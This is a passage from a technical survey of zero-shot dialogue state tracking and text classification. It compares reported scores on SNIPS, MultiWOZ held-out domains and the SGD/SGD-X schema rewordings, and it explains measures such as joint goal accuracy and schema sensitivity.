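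The size of this gap depends on how researchers sort the test items. Coach, an earlier system, has an average F1 of 37.4 in both Wang and colleagues' results and *Linguistically-Enriched and Context-Aware Zero-shot Slot Filling* (Siddique, Jamour and Hristidis, 2021). But its score on unseen slots is 9.3 in Wang and colleagues' results and 34.2 in Siddique and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues point out that Coach's developers put a whole request in the "unseen" group if it contained any unseen slot. Such a request may also contain seen slots, which raise the score. Siddique and colleagues may have sorted requests the same way.

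LEONA, the system built by Siddique and colleagues, scored 63.5 on seen slots and 40.1 on unseen slots in SNIPS. On MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about travel, it scored 77.7 and 59.6. Its scores were highest, at 91.9 and 81.7, on the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which includes a written description of each slot. They suggest that SNIPS is hard partly because it has no such descriptions, and slot names like "object_type" give a system very little information.

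LEONA was also tested with several intents held out at once. Its average F1 on SNIPS was 17.1 after training on about a quarter of the intents, 29.0 with half and 42.2 with three quarters. The usual protocol trains on six of the seven domains, which makes it a fairly easy test.

### The five usable domains of MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ contains conversations between two people, one acting as a tourist in Cambridge and the other as the assistant. It has 8,438 dialogues for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and many cover several domains. *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tracker called TRADE and tested it on domains left out of training. Later work has largely followed this setup.

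Five of the seven domains are usable: attractions, hotels, restaurants, taxis and trains. The police domain has only 46 dialogues and the hospital domain 38 (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, *HiCoLoRA*, 2025). Both also occur only in the training set, so neither has test dialogues (Yang, Lei and colleagues, *A Dual Prompt Learning Framework for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking*, 2022).

*UNO-DST* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists which slots occur in which domain. The table below combines this list with the dialogue counts in HiCoLoRA.

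| Domain left out | Its slots | Slots found in no other domain | Training dialogues that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 3 | none | 5,721 |
| Hotel | 10 | stars, internet, parking, length of stay | 5,057 |
| Restaurant | 7 | food, booking time | 4,625 |
| Taxi | 4 | none | 6,784 |
| Train | 6 | none | 5,335 |

By this count, three of the five domains have no unseen slots when held out. The attraction domain's area, name and type slots also appear in the hotel domain, and all four taxi slots appear in the train domain. But slots with the same name can differ in meaning. An attraction's type might be "museum", while a hotel's is "hotel" or "guest house".

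The last column assumes that researchers drop every training dialogue that touches the held-out domain, as Zhang and colleagues do. The original setup was looser. *Learning to Memorize in Neural Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), a thesis that covers TRADE, allows the same conversation to appear in both the source and target domains, as long as no training example requires the model to extract a target slot. A model could therefore train on restaurant conversations that include hotel bookings without ever having to extract a hotel slot.

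### Joint goal accuracy

The standard measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the predicted state matches the reference state exactly. One wrong slot therefore makes the whole turn wrong. The formula is (1/T) · Σ 1[Ŝₜ = Sₜ], where T is the number of turns, Ŝₜ and Sₜ are the predicted and reference states at turn t, and 1[·] is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a system gets each slot right 95% of the time and its errors on different slots are independent. It then gets a five-slot state right 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time and a ten-slot state right 0.95¹⁰ = 60% of the time. Under the same independence assumption, a score of 20% on the ten hotel slots corresponds to about 85% per slot, which would give 52% on the four taxi slots and 61% on the three attraction slots. Domains with few slots therefore look easier to transfer to even if the system handles every slot equally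 well.

Real errors aren't independent, because the state accumulates and a wrong value stays wrong until the system corrects it. In an eight-turn dialogue, an uncorrected mistake at turn 3 leaves two of the eight turns correct (25%), while the same mistake at turn 7 leaves six (75%). *Zero-Shot Transfer Learning with Synthesized Data for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) measured this effect for TRADE on restaurants. Accuracy fell as turns and slots accumulated, both for a model trained on all domains and for one trained on artificial restaurant dialogues instead of real ones. The model trained on artificial dialogues lost more in later turns.

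Empty states, by contrast, probably inflate taxi scores. Before the caller mentions a taxi, the correct taxi state is empty, so a system that extracts nothing is right. People tend to order a taxi late in the conversation, after choosing the places it will connect.

Some measures are more forgiving than joint goal accuracy. Average goal accuracy scores each active slot separately, but according to *Beyond More Context* (2025) it is often saturated, with most systems scoring too close to the top to be told apart. A system's scores on the two kinds of measure can differ greatly. In Li and colleagues' function-calling study, GPT-4 had a slot F1 of 85.1 on hotels but a joint goal accuracy of 45.2.

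Papers also report joint goal accuracy at three levels. A per-domain score covers only the slots of one domain, the average score is the mean of the five per-domain scores, and the overall score requires the slots of all domains to be right at once. For GPT-4 in the function-calling study, the average was 62.6 and the overall score 38.7. Systems trained with one domain left out usually have no overall zero-shot score, because the protocol produces five systems, each with only one unseen domain.

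Wu and colleagues' abstract gives TRADE 48.62% on all five domains after full training and 60.58% on "one of the zero-shot domains". The second figure covers a single domain, almost certainly taxis, so it doesn't show that TRADE did better without training data. Later tables of zero-shot results give TRADE 59.2 on taxis and no more than 22.4 on any other domain.

### Scores on different versions of the dataset

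Researchers have corrected MultiWOZ's labels several times, starting with version 2.1, which fixed some of the errors in version 2.0's dialogue states. Joint goal accuracy is very sensitive to such errors. If 2% of the reference values for each slot were wrong, independently of the other slots, a flawless system would match a ten-slot reference state only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

Some corrections change scores less than others. Li and colleagues ran seven open models on version 2.1 and again on version 2.2, where the models also had to write the assistant's replies. Six of the seven overall scores changed by less than a quarter of a point, and the other rose by two points. Version 2.4 corrected the test set's labels more thoroughly. *DarwinTOD* (2026) compares it with 2.1 for one assistant running on four language models. The share of dialogues in which the assistant met all the user's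 goals was 1.8 to 2.4 points higher on 2.4. The effect on joint goal accuracy, a different measure, may well be larger, since a single wrong label can cause every later turn to be marked wrong.

### Systems trained on the other four domains

TRADE reads the dialogue together with the name of a domain and slot, such as "taxi departure", and then writes the value, copying words from the dialogue where it can. It uses the same weights for every slot, so a new slot needs only a name. After learning to find where a train departs from, TRADE might also find where a taxi departs from. With each of MultiWOZ's five domains held out in turn, it trained on the other four and averaged 25.7 on the held-out domain.

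"Few-shot" here usually means a percentage of the training data. For TRADE, it meant 1% of the held-out domain's dialogues, about 20 to 30. Yang and colleagues' few-shot tests instead use 1% or more of the whole dataset and hold out no domain. With 1%, TRADE scored 9.7 on version 2.0 and their own system scored 33.7. With 25%, the scores were 41.4 and 51.2.

T5DST (2021) gave T5-small, a pretrained model with about 60 million weights, a short description of each slot instead of the bare slot name. It also trained on the other four domains. Li and colleagues list its average as 35.2, Zhang and colleagues list it as 33.1, and the UNO-DST researchers got 32.4 when they ran it. A difference of two or three points between methods in this literature may therefore not show that one is better.

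Another approach turns each slot into a question, such as "What area is the hotel in?" TransferQA (2021) used the larger T5-large and trained on general question-answering data, including questions that the text doesn't answer so that it would also learn to return nothing. It averaged 35.8. Li and colleagues group it with systems trained on MultiWOZ's other domains, though its developers presented it as transfer from a different task.

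UNO-DST adds unlabelled conversations from the held-out domain to training. Li and colleagues first trained a T5 model on the other four domains, both to answer a question about a slot's value and to name the slot when the value is blanked out of the dialogue. They then ran the model on the unlabelled conversations and trained it on the examples where the two tasks agreed. For instance, they kept an example if the model extracted "London" as the destination and, with "London" hidden, named the missing slot as destination. Average accuracy rose from 36.6 to 40.8, and to 42.7 after three rounds. Most of the first gain came from trains, where accuracy rose from 31.7 to 48.9, while accuracy on taxis fell slightly.

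Two of the four hotel-only slots, parking and internet, are not useful in this procedure. Their values are "yes" or "no", which typically don't appear in the conversation, so there is nothing to blank out. The unseen hotel slots generally had lower accuracy than the seen ones.

### Systems that receive only a prompt

General-purpose models need no dialogue training, and the best prompted results soon passed those of the small trained systems. IC-DST (2022), which shows OpenAI's Codex a few worked examples chosen to suit each conversation, averaged 57.0 in Li and colleagues' comparison, where a footnote marks it as not strictly zero-shot. Heck and colleagues (2023) reached 56.4 by giving GPT-3.5 a description of the task and the slots, with no examples. InstructTODS, which also uses no examples, scored only 42.0 with GPT-3.5 and 48.2 with GPT-4. The 14-point gap between the two GPT-3.5 results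 reflects how the researchers set up the task, and perhaps which version of the model they used.

The domain of the examples matters too. UNO-DST reports a small test on 100 conversations about trains, run three times. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 34.9 with examples from other domains and 54.2 with train conversations that the model had labelled itself.

Li and colleagues' own method treats each domain as a function that the model can call, as chat models call a calculator or a search engine. The hotel function has a name, a description and a list of arguments, such as price range, with their permitted values. At each turn the model picks a function from a short list, is then given that function's full specification, and fills in the arguments. Its earlier calls stay in the conversation as a record of the state so far. Putting all the specifications in one prompt instead lowered GPT-3.5's overall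 accuracy from 38.6 to 30.2 and cost more.

GPT-4 averaged 62.6 with this method and GPT-3.5 averaged 61.3, both without examples or further training. Some of the remaining errors come from picking the wrong function. GPT-4 picked the right one 88.6% of the time, and giving it the right function raised its overall score from 38.7 to 44.4.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, LLaMA2-13B, on 7,200 dialogues from 36 domains in other datasets. It averaged 59.5 without examples, against 49.3 for the original model with five examples. They consider this a harder test than training on MultiWOZ's other domains, because none of the training data comes from MultiWOZ. Zhang and colleagues object that the 36 domains overlap with the test domains. This is a fair objection, since two of the training datasets, CamRest676 and WOZ, consist of dialogues with people looking for restaurants in Cambridge.

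### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of new weights added to a pretrained model whose own weights stay fixed. LoRA, the common form, changes a layer's computation from W₀x to W₀x + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices. For a 512-by-512 weight matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 8,192 numbers and keeps the original 262,144 fixed. Researchers hope that a model that changes less during training will forget less of what it could use in a new domain.

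HiCoLoRA, from September 2025, uses one adapter for the conversation and another for the slot descriptions. It also groups slots with similar descriptions, so that the arrival-time slots for trains and taxis can share weights. Zhang and colleagues started from PPTOD-small, a version of T5-small pretrained on dialogues, and trained it on the four MultiWOZ domains that weren't held out. HiCoLoRA averaged 40.8, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over five training runs, compared with 38.7 for DualLoRA, the best earlier adapter method. Without the grouping, HiCoLoRA's average fell to 37.8.

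Another trained system, CAPID (2024), has a better reported average of 50.1. It uses GPT-4 to help write the question for each slot and two larger T5 models for the rest. The HiCoLoRA paper lists that average beside five domain scores that average 51.6, so one of the numbers must be wrong. With T5-base and T5-small, CAPID averaged 40.7.

A much larger starting model made more difference than the design of the adapter. On Qwen2.5-14B, an open chat model, HiCoLoRA averaged 62.0. On LLaMA2-13B it averaged 60.0 after training on MultiWOZ's other domains and 63.1 after training on the 7,200 dialogues from the function-calling study. Zhang and colleagues' complaint about overlapping domains also applies to the 63.1 result, and it may apply to their small model, since PPTOD was itself pretrained on a varied collection of dialogue datasets.

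| System | Labelled data used for training | Hotel | Taxi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE (2019) | MultiWOZ, other four domains | 14.2 | 59.2 | 25.7 |
| T5DST (2021) | MultiWOZ, other four domains | 21.2 | 64.6 | 35.2 |
| TransferQA (2021) | question answering | 22.7 | 61.9 | 35.8 |
| UNO-DST (2023), one round | other four domains, plus unlabelled target dialogues | 25.7 | 65.5 | 40.8 |
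| HiCoLoRA on PPTOD-small (2025) | MultiWOZ, other four domains | 20.4 | 68.9 | 40.8 |
| HiCoLoRA on Qwen2.5-14B (2025) | MultiWOZ, other four domains | 44.0 | 71.0 | 62.0 |
| IC-DST with Codex (2022) | target-domain data, to choose examples | 46.7 | 71.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with instructions (2023) | none | 42.0 | 70.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 with function calling (2024) | none | 45.2 | 76.4 | 62.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B with function calling (2024) | 7,200 dialogues from other datasets | 46.8 | 67.5 | 59.5 |

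Results from the prompted models help to explain why hotels are so hard. HiCoLoRA on PPTOD-small scored 25 points lower on hotels than on the other four domains on average, which may be partly because four slots appear only in hotels. GPT-4, which was not trained on any of the five domains for this test, still scored 22 points lower on hotels than its average on the rest. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than the hotel-only slots, most likely the need to get up to ten slots right at once.

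Zhang and colleagues tested the value of closely related domains by removing all the transport domains from training. Accuracy fell from 68.6 to 62.8 on taxis and from 44.9 to 38.8 on trains. These losses are small, given that the main slots of both domains no longer appeared in the rest of MultiWOZ. However, the experiment also involved the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, where the list of removed domains includes buses and trains but not flights, so some departures and destinations may have stayed in training.

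### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*) tested five models on the same five domains of version 2.1, using instructions based on Heck and colleagues'. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 62.1, GPT-4o 57.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 35.3. These models are now old, and the single prompt may have suited some better than others. Adding remarks by a second user, without changing what the first user wanted, lowered Claude's score by 3.3 points and GPT-4o's by 3.5.

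The highest averages from 2024 and 2025 are 63.1 for HiCoLoRA trained on outside dialogues, 62.6 for GPT-4 with function calling, 62.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.0 for HiCoLoRA on Qwen2.5-14B. All four are averages of per-domain scores on version 2.1, but the training data differ too much for the order to mean anything. A one-point gap is also smaller than the disagreement over T5DST's score.

The 2026 studies measure other things. *GEM* (2026) reports a joint goal accuracy of 10.3 for Llama 3.1 8B on version 2.2, without examples. Song and colleagues reported an average of 28.0 for the same model on version 2.1. The GEM figure appears to be an overall score, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean the model did worse. DarwinTOD compares dataset versions by task completion, and its 98.3% with GPT-5.1 on version 2.4 is the share of users who got everything they asked for.

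*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) held out dialogues rather than domains. On average, the five recent open models it tested wrote exactly correct database queries during a conversation 31.8% of the time. Some errors occur when users change their minds. If a caller moves a booking from Friday to Saturday, the model's internal representation still contains "Friday", and experiments showed that this old value continues to affect the model's behavior. The same problem occurs in seen domains, so a low zero-shot score is not entirely due to failed transfer.

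*Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) tests transfer from one dialogue dataset to another with spoken input. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only a prompt, did worse than a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model on the dataset Gemma was trained on, but better on the new one. Gemma did better on the new dataset too once its training included written dialogues from that dataset.

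## Dialogue services known only from a written description

Each MultiWOZ domain contains only one service, but real assistants work with many services that do the same job differently. One airline's booking service may require the number of stops, while another only requires whether the customer wants a direct flight. *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) released the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) to test whether one model can handle a service not seen in training, given only a written description of it.

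### What a schema contains

The description is a schema that lists the service's intents, such as finding a restaurant or reserving a table, and its slots. Every intent and slot has a short name and a plain-English description. Each intent also has required slots, which the assistant must fill before it can call the service, and optional ones with default values. For slots labelled categorical, the schema lists every permitted value. For others, such as dates and film titles, the model has to copy the value from the conversation. Names and values differ between services, so one may record gender as "male" and "female" and another as "M" and "F".

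SGD covers 45 simulated services in 20 domains. Its training set has 16,142 conversations covering 26 services in 16 domains. Two programs, one simulating the user and one the assistant, generated an outline of each conversation, and crowd workers rewrote the outline in natural English. The labels come from the programs, so errors are rare, whereas an earlier check found annotation errors in 40% of MultiWOZ's turns.

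The test conversations use 21 services, according to *Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2020), the report on a competition that used the dataset. Six of these services also appear in training, and 77% of the test turns involve at least one of the 15 that do not. Four of the 15 belong to new domains (alarms, messaging, payments and trains). The other 11 are new services in familiar domains, such as another restaurant-booking service with its own slots.

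### From a schema entry to a prediction

Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2022) give an example in *SGD-X* from the payment service, which does not appear in the training data. One slot is named "payment method" and described as "The source of money used for making the payment", and its values include "credit card" and "app balance". A user writes "I need to make a payment from my visa."

The tracker in this example, T5DST, is a T5 model fine-tuned on SGD. It is a different model from the T5DST in the previous section, which another team built for MultiWOZ. The SGD model's input is the conversation, the name of the service, and the name and description of one slot. It correctly outputs "credit card", which requires connecting "source of money" with what the user is paying with, although it was never trained on a payment service. The model runs once per slot, so a service with ten slots needs ten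 runs per turn. It outputs "none" for any slot the user hasn't mentioned.

D3ST, a later tracker from *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling* (Zhao, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), needs only one run. Its input lists all the descriptions by number, without the slot names, and its output pairs numbers with values. One hand-written test used a service for submitting papers to conferences, which is unlike anything in SGD. Descriptions 0 to 4 covered the conference, the paper's title, its first author, its research areas and an email address. The user mentioned everything except the research areas, and the model correctly filled the other four slots and left out number 3. Zhao and colleagues shuffle the numbers for every training example so that the model can't learn to associate a particular number with a particular slot.

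### Seen and unseen services since 2019

The baseline model released with the Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) dataset uses BERT to embed each schema entry in advance, then compares these fixed embeddings with the latest exchange. Its joint goal accuracy was 41.3% on seen services and 20.0% on unseen ones. SGD's version of this measure counts only the services in use at that turn and gives partial credit for near matches on open slots, so the scores are not comparable with those on MultiWOZ.

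Twenty-five teams entered the competition. The winner and Team 10 scored almost the same on seen services (92.4 and 92.0), but on unseen services the winner scored 84.6 and Team 10 scored 61.9. A test on seen services alone would not have shown this gap. One team's model, described as having no pretrained text encoder, scored 73.6 on seen services and 24.1 on unseen ones.

| System | Seen services | Unseen services | Gap | Relative drop |
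|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (2019) | 41.3 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 52% |
| Team 10 (2020) | 92.0 | 61.9 | 30.1 | 33% |
| Competition winner (2020) | 92.4 | 84.6 | 7.8 | 8% |
| D3ST, 220 million weights (2022) | 92.5 | 66.4 | 26.1 | 28% |
| D3ST, 770 million weights (2022) | 93.8 | 75.4 | 18.4 | 20% |
| D3ST, 11 billion weights (2022) | 95.8 | 83.3 | 12.5 | 13% |

The baseline has a smaller gap between seen and unseen services than the smallest D3ST, but only because it does badly on both. Making D3ST larger adds little on seen services but 17 points on unseen ones. The winner did better on unseen services than the largest D3ST with a much smaller model, but it also had hand-written rules and extra training conversations, which the team made by translating the originals into Chinese and back.

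The table omits *SGD-QA* (Zhang, Noroozi and colleagues, 2021) because the paper reports scores only on the development set, where fewer turns involve unseen services than in the test set. The model runs BERT on the latest exchange together with one schema entry at a time, as if the entry were a question about the text. It scores 57.5 on seen services and 45.7 on unseen ones, against 61.2 and 29.3 for the baseline on the same data. Reading the entry and the conversation together narrowed the gap from 32 points to 12, but lowered the score on seen services by 3.7 points.

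Some of the progress on SGD comes from extra rules for combining each turn's predictions into a state, and has little to do with understanding descriptions. The SGD-QA paper also compares trackers with and without such rules. SPPD, a competition entry, scored 41.9 on the development set without its rules and 84.0 with them. But rules can't make up for poor understanding of a new schema. FastSGT, which like the baseline encodes the conversation once per turn rather than once per schema entry, gained 19 points from rules on seen services and only 3 on unseen ones.

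Zhao and colleagues tested how much the words in the schema matter by training the largest D3ST in three ways. It scored 86.4 overall with descriptions, 79.7 with only slot and intent names, and 64.8 with the letters of those names scrambled. About a quarter of the scored turns belong to seen services, so even if the model made no mistakes on those, it scored at least 53 on unseen services with scrambled names. The permitted values of categorical slots stayed readable, and the model could presumably guess many other slots from the conversation. A fair part of the score on an unseen service therefore doesn't require a description.

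Good descriptions also leave things out. The same D3ST model scored 28.9 on MultiWOZ 2.4 when trained on SGD, compared with 75.9 when trained on MultiWOZ. When trained on MultiWOZ and tested on SGD, it scored 23.1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the datasets' schemas and to knowledge that a schema doesn't capture, which probably includes the annotators' conventions.

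### Familiar names in unseen services

Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the intent names and 65% of the slot names in the schemas of the 15 unseen services also appear verbatim in the training schemas. As in MultiWOZ, though, the same name can mean different things. Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Grounding Description-Driven Dialogue State Trackers with Knowledge-Seeking Turns* that a slot called "location" refers to a city in training but to an address in the test set. Lee and colleagues also report that 60% to 100% of the slot names in a held-out MultiWOZ domain are familiar, in line with the slot counts in the previous section.

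The descriptions are worded uniformly too. For example, every description of a yes-or-no slot begins with "Boolean flag" or "Whether". A model fine-tuned on such schemas might learn to rely on this wording, and its test score would not drop as a result.

To check this, Lee and colleagues had more than 400 crowd workers rewrite the schemas. To keep workers from copying the original wording, those who wrote names usually saw only the descriptions, and those who wrote descriptions usually saw only the names. Lee and colleagues removed inaccurate rewrites and kept five versions of each name and description, which gave five complete rewordings of every schema, from v1, the closest to the original, to v5, the most distant. On average, only 8% of slot names and 2% of intent names in the reworded unseen schemas match a name in training. The conversations and the correct answers stay the same.

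Trackers are meant to train on the original schemas and then be tested on all five rewordings. The main score is the average joint goal accuracy over the five. A second measure, schema sensitivity, captures how much the predictions change with the wording:

SS = (1/|T|) · Σₜ sₜ / x̄ₜ

T is the set of test turns, and xₜₖ is the score on turn t with version k. For each turn t, x̄ₜ is the mean score over the K = 5 versions, and sₜ is the sample standard deviation of those scores, √(Σₖ (xₜₖ − x̄ₜ)² / (K − 1)).

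Suppose a tracker gets a turn right with four versions and wrong with one. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.447, so the turn contributes 0.56. If it is right with only one version, the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 0.2, and the turn contributes 2.24. A turn that is wrong with all five has no variation and presumably counts as zero, so a tracker that is always wrong would look perfectly stable. Lee and colleagues accept that an inaccurate tracker can get a good sensitivity score, and they make average accuracy the primary measure. (They multiply sensitivity by 100, but Zhao and colleagues don't, so 27 in one paper is 0.27 in the other.)

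They tested T5DST and SGP-DST, a BERT-based tracker.

| Tracker | Services | Original schemas | Average of five rewordings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST | seen | 80.1 | 60.7 | 24.3% |
| SGP-DST | unseen | 54.0 | 46.3 | 14.3% |
| SGP-DST | all | 60.5 | 49.9 | 17.6% |
| T5DST | seen | 89.7 | 79.3 | 11.6% |
| T5DST | unseen | 66.9 | 58.9 | 12.0% |
| T5DST | all | 72.6 | 64.0 | 11.9% |

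The tracker has trained on the reworded "seen" services under other names, so we can compare the effect of new wording with the effect of a new service. T5DST loses 10 points when a known service is reworded, 23 on an unseen service with the original wording, and 31 on an unseen service that is also reworded. New wording is therefore a problem, but a smaller one than a new service.

The payment slot shows how a change of wording can cause an error. In v5 its name is "money withdrawal source" and its description is "What is being used to pay, either app balance or debit/credit card". With this wording, T5DST answers "app balance" for the user with the Visa card. Lee and colleagues suggest that the word "withdrawal" biased the model towards "balance", because both words occur in a banking schema from training.

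Some of the losses may not reflect a weakness in the tracker, because some rewordings change the schema's content as well as its style. In the weather service, the original description "Name of the city" becomes the vaguer "Name of place" in v1, and T5DST no longer finds a city in a question about the weather in Portland. Other rewordings add information, for example by ending a slot name in "yes or no".

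The size of the loss also depends on how the tracker was trained. Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *More Robust Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking via Tree-Based Paraphrase Ranking*, trained their own T5DST for 20,000 steps, compared with 50,000 for Lee and colleagues. Their model scored 70.0 on the original schemas, close to the earlier model's 72.6, but only 50.4 on the reworded ones, where the earlier model scored 64.0. Their model's relative loss was 28%, more than twice that of the earlier model.

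Larger models were not clearly more stable. D3ST with 770 million weights fell from 80.0 to an average of 75.3, a sensitivity of 0.26, and D3ST with 11 billion weights fell from 86.4 to an average of 77.8, a sensitivity of 0.27. On v5, the most distant rewording, the larger model lost its advantage, scoring 68.9 to the smaller model's 69.1.

### Making trackers less dependent on wording

To make the models handle reworded schemas better, Lee and colleagues trained them on more varied schemas. They used Google Translate to translate the training schemas into Mandarin, Korean and Japanese and back, and added the results to the originals. Average accuracy on the reworded schemas rose from 64.0 to 70.8 for T5DST and from 49.9 to 54.1 for SGP-DST. The translations are easy to produce but sometimes wrong, as when "amount" came back from Korean as "sheep".

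Coca and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to produce 500 candidates for each description. Their method then picked five that differed in wording but kept the meaning, as judged by a language-inference model. Some still got the meaning wrong, such as "The rating is average, so it's not perfect" for a doctor's average review rating.

Their other approach puts example questions into the prompt. In many turns of SGD's conversations, the assistant asks for a slot, such as "In which location should I check?" for the city in a weather request. They add a question like this to the slot's description, and one version also includes the slot name. For prompt ensembling, they run the same model three times with different questions and keep the most common answer.

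The table gives the results for D3ST with 220 million weights, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Original schemas | Average of five rewordings | Rewordings, unseen services | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas only | 69.8 | 56.5 | 50.8 | 70.1 |
| Plus back-translated schemas | 72.1 | 62.2 | 54.9 | 53.1 |
| Plus selected machine paraphrases | 71.2 | 63.9 | 56.6 | 46.5 |
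| Plus the crowd workers' rewordings | 73.8 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 27.9 |
| Example questions and slot names in the prompt | 74.7 | 72.0 | 65.6 | 23.7 |
| The same, with three prompts | 75.0 | 72.8 | 66.6 | 19.2 |

Example questions did better overall than training on the crowd workers' rewordings, even though that training has an unfair advantage on seen services, where the model was trained on the exact test wording. Ensembling added less, but it helped more when the prompts left out the slot names, raising the average on the rewordings from 69.5 to 71.7.

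Example questions are a slightly different kind of help from a better-written schema, because someone has to supply them for each new service. Coca and colleagues selected five per slot by hand, apparently from SGD's own conversations even for the unseen services. A developer with a new service would have to write them, which is much less work than labelling conversations, but the result is no longer transfer from a description alone.

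### From dialogue services to tools

Assistants now encounter unfamiliar services mainly as tools. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A tool's developer publishes its name, a description and a specification of its inputs, and a model reads these when it needs them. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) matches SGD intents to MCP tools and required slots to required inputs, and notes that plain-English descriptions serve the same purpose in both. Schlapbach argues that SGD's design was sound, but that both formats should also record how a call can fail and which tools depend on each other. He draws on experience with more than ten cooperating agents, but does not test how the wording of descriptions affects performance.

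If the mapping is right, SGD-X's criticism also applies to tools, since many developers with different habits write tool descriptions. *SAGE* (Khoury, Lin and Mishra, 2026) uses the SGD-X rewordings for a different purpose. It presents a program that judges a dialogue agent by checking each change to the dialogue state against the schema, and it uses the rewordings to test the program's robustness. This test measures how stable the judge is, not whether an agent calls the right tool when the description changes.

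This evidence leaves open whether current models still depend on wording when they call unfamiliar tools. The sensitivity scores above all come from BERT and T5 models fine-tuned on 26 uniformly written schemas, and Lee and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reduced their models' general language ability. A prompted model does not go through that fine-tuning and has probably been trained on a great deal of software documentation in many styles, so it may well be less sensitive. But no model can recover a distinction that the description leaves out, and vague descriptions are more likely to mislead a model when it must choose from a long list of similar tools.

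SGD-X pairs the same conversations with five versions of each schema, which is most of what a direct test needs. Researchers could run a current model on all five versions with only a prompt, and report its average accuracy and sensitivity alongside its score on the original schemas. New rewordings would be better, because the existing five have been public for years and models may have been trained on them.

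## Classifying text into categories named only at test time

A text classifier can handle new categories if the user supplies them as words or short sentences along with the text. The model then picks the category that fits best. Four kinds of model can do this without labelled examples, and they differ in how they compare a text with a category. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) tested all four on the same 22 datasets.

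### Four ways to score a category

Suppose a news site wants to file the sentence "The club has sold its striker to pay off the stadium loan" under sport, business or politics. It first turns each name into a category sentence, such as "This text is about sport." This example uses Aarab's formulas with invented numbers.

An entailment model is a network fine-tuned on natural language inference. It takes the news sentence as the premise and a category sentence as the hypothesis, and produces one number each for "implied", "neutral" and "contradicted". If these are e, n and c, the category's score is e − log(exp(n) + exp(c)), the log odds that the text implies the category sentence. If the numbers for sport are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the score is 1.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79. Business might get a probability of 0.41 and politics 0.01. The model scores each category separately,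 so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

An embedding model computes an embedding for the text and one for each category sentence, then compares them by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), the measure that BOSS used for whole datasets. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the text is (4, 3) and sport is (5, 2), their similarity is 26 / (5 × 5.39) = 0.97. For business at (2, 4) and politics at (−1, 3), the similarities are 0.89 and 0.32.

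A reranker is a search engine component that scores how relevant each document in a shortlist is to a query. For classification, the news sentence is the query and the category sentences are the documents. Qwen3-Reranker, a recent example, is a language model prompted to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the document fits the query. Its score is exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)), where y and n are the numbers the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. If these are 3.0 and 1.0 for the sport category, the score is 0.88.

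A prompted language model receives the text and all the categories at once, as a multiple-choice question with options A, B and C. The prompt ends just before the answer. The software takes the model's scores for the three letters as the next word and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 5.0, 3.8 and 0.5 become probabilities of 0.76, 0.23 and 0.01.

| Kind of model | Sport | Business | Politics | Model runs per text with 77 categories |
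|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 77 |
| Embedding | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 1, after embedding the categories once |
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 77 |
| Prompted language model | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 1 |

All four methods choose sport here, but scores from different kinds of model are not comparable. The first three methods score each category by itself, so adding a fourth category or changing the order does not change the existing scores. With a prompted language model, either change can affect every probability. The embedding model is the only one that processes the text and the category separately, which makes it fast but gives it less information for judging whether they match.

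### The first protocols

Yin and colleagues proposed the entailment method and three tasks for testing it in 2019. The first task is to sort Yahoo questions into ten topics, the second to recognise nine emotions in short texts such as tweets and fairy tales, and the third to recognise eleven kinds of emergency, such as a water shortage or violent crime. The emotion and emergency tasks also allow the answer "none".

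In the test with partially unseen labels, a BERT model trained on MultiNLI and then on the seen categories scored 5 to 10 points higher on unseen categories than a BERT model without the MultiNLI step. The model trained on MultiNLI did slightly worse on seen topics and emotions.

They also biased predictions against the seen categories, as Chao and colleagues had done for photographs, choosing a seen category only if its probability exceeded that of the most probable unseen one by more than 0.05. They set this margin using development data that included labelled examples of the unseen categories, so the test was not entirely free of labels.

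In the harder test, with no labelled data for the task, a combination of three entailment models reached 45.7% accuracy on topics, where guessing gets 10%. Its F1, weighted by category size, was 25.2 on emotions and 38.0 on emergencies. Chang and colleagues' 2008 method scored 28.6 on topics, 8.0 on emotions and 26.0 on emergencies. A BERT model trained to match Wikipedia articles with their categories did better than the entailment models on topics (52.1) and worse on the other two tasks. Wikipedia categories are mostly topics, so its training data was similar to the topic task.

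Three tasks are too few to show how a method performs across domains. According to *LIME* (2022), entailment models rely heavily on lexical patterns, so their performance varies widely between domains.

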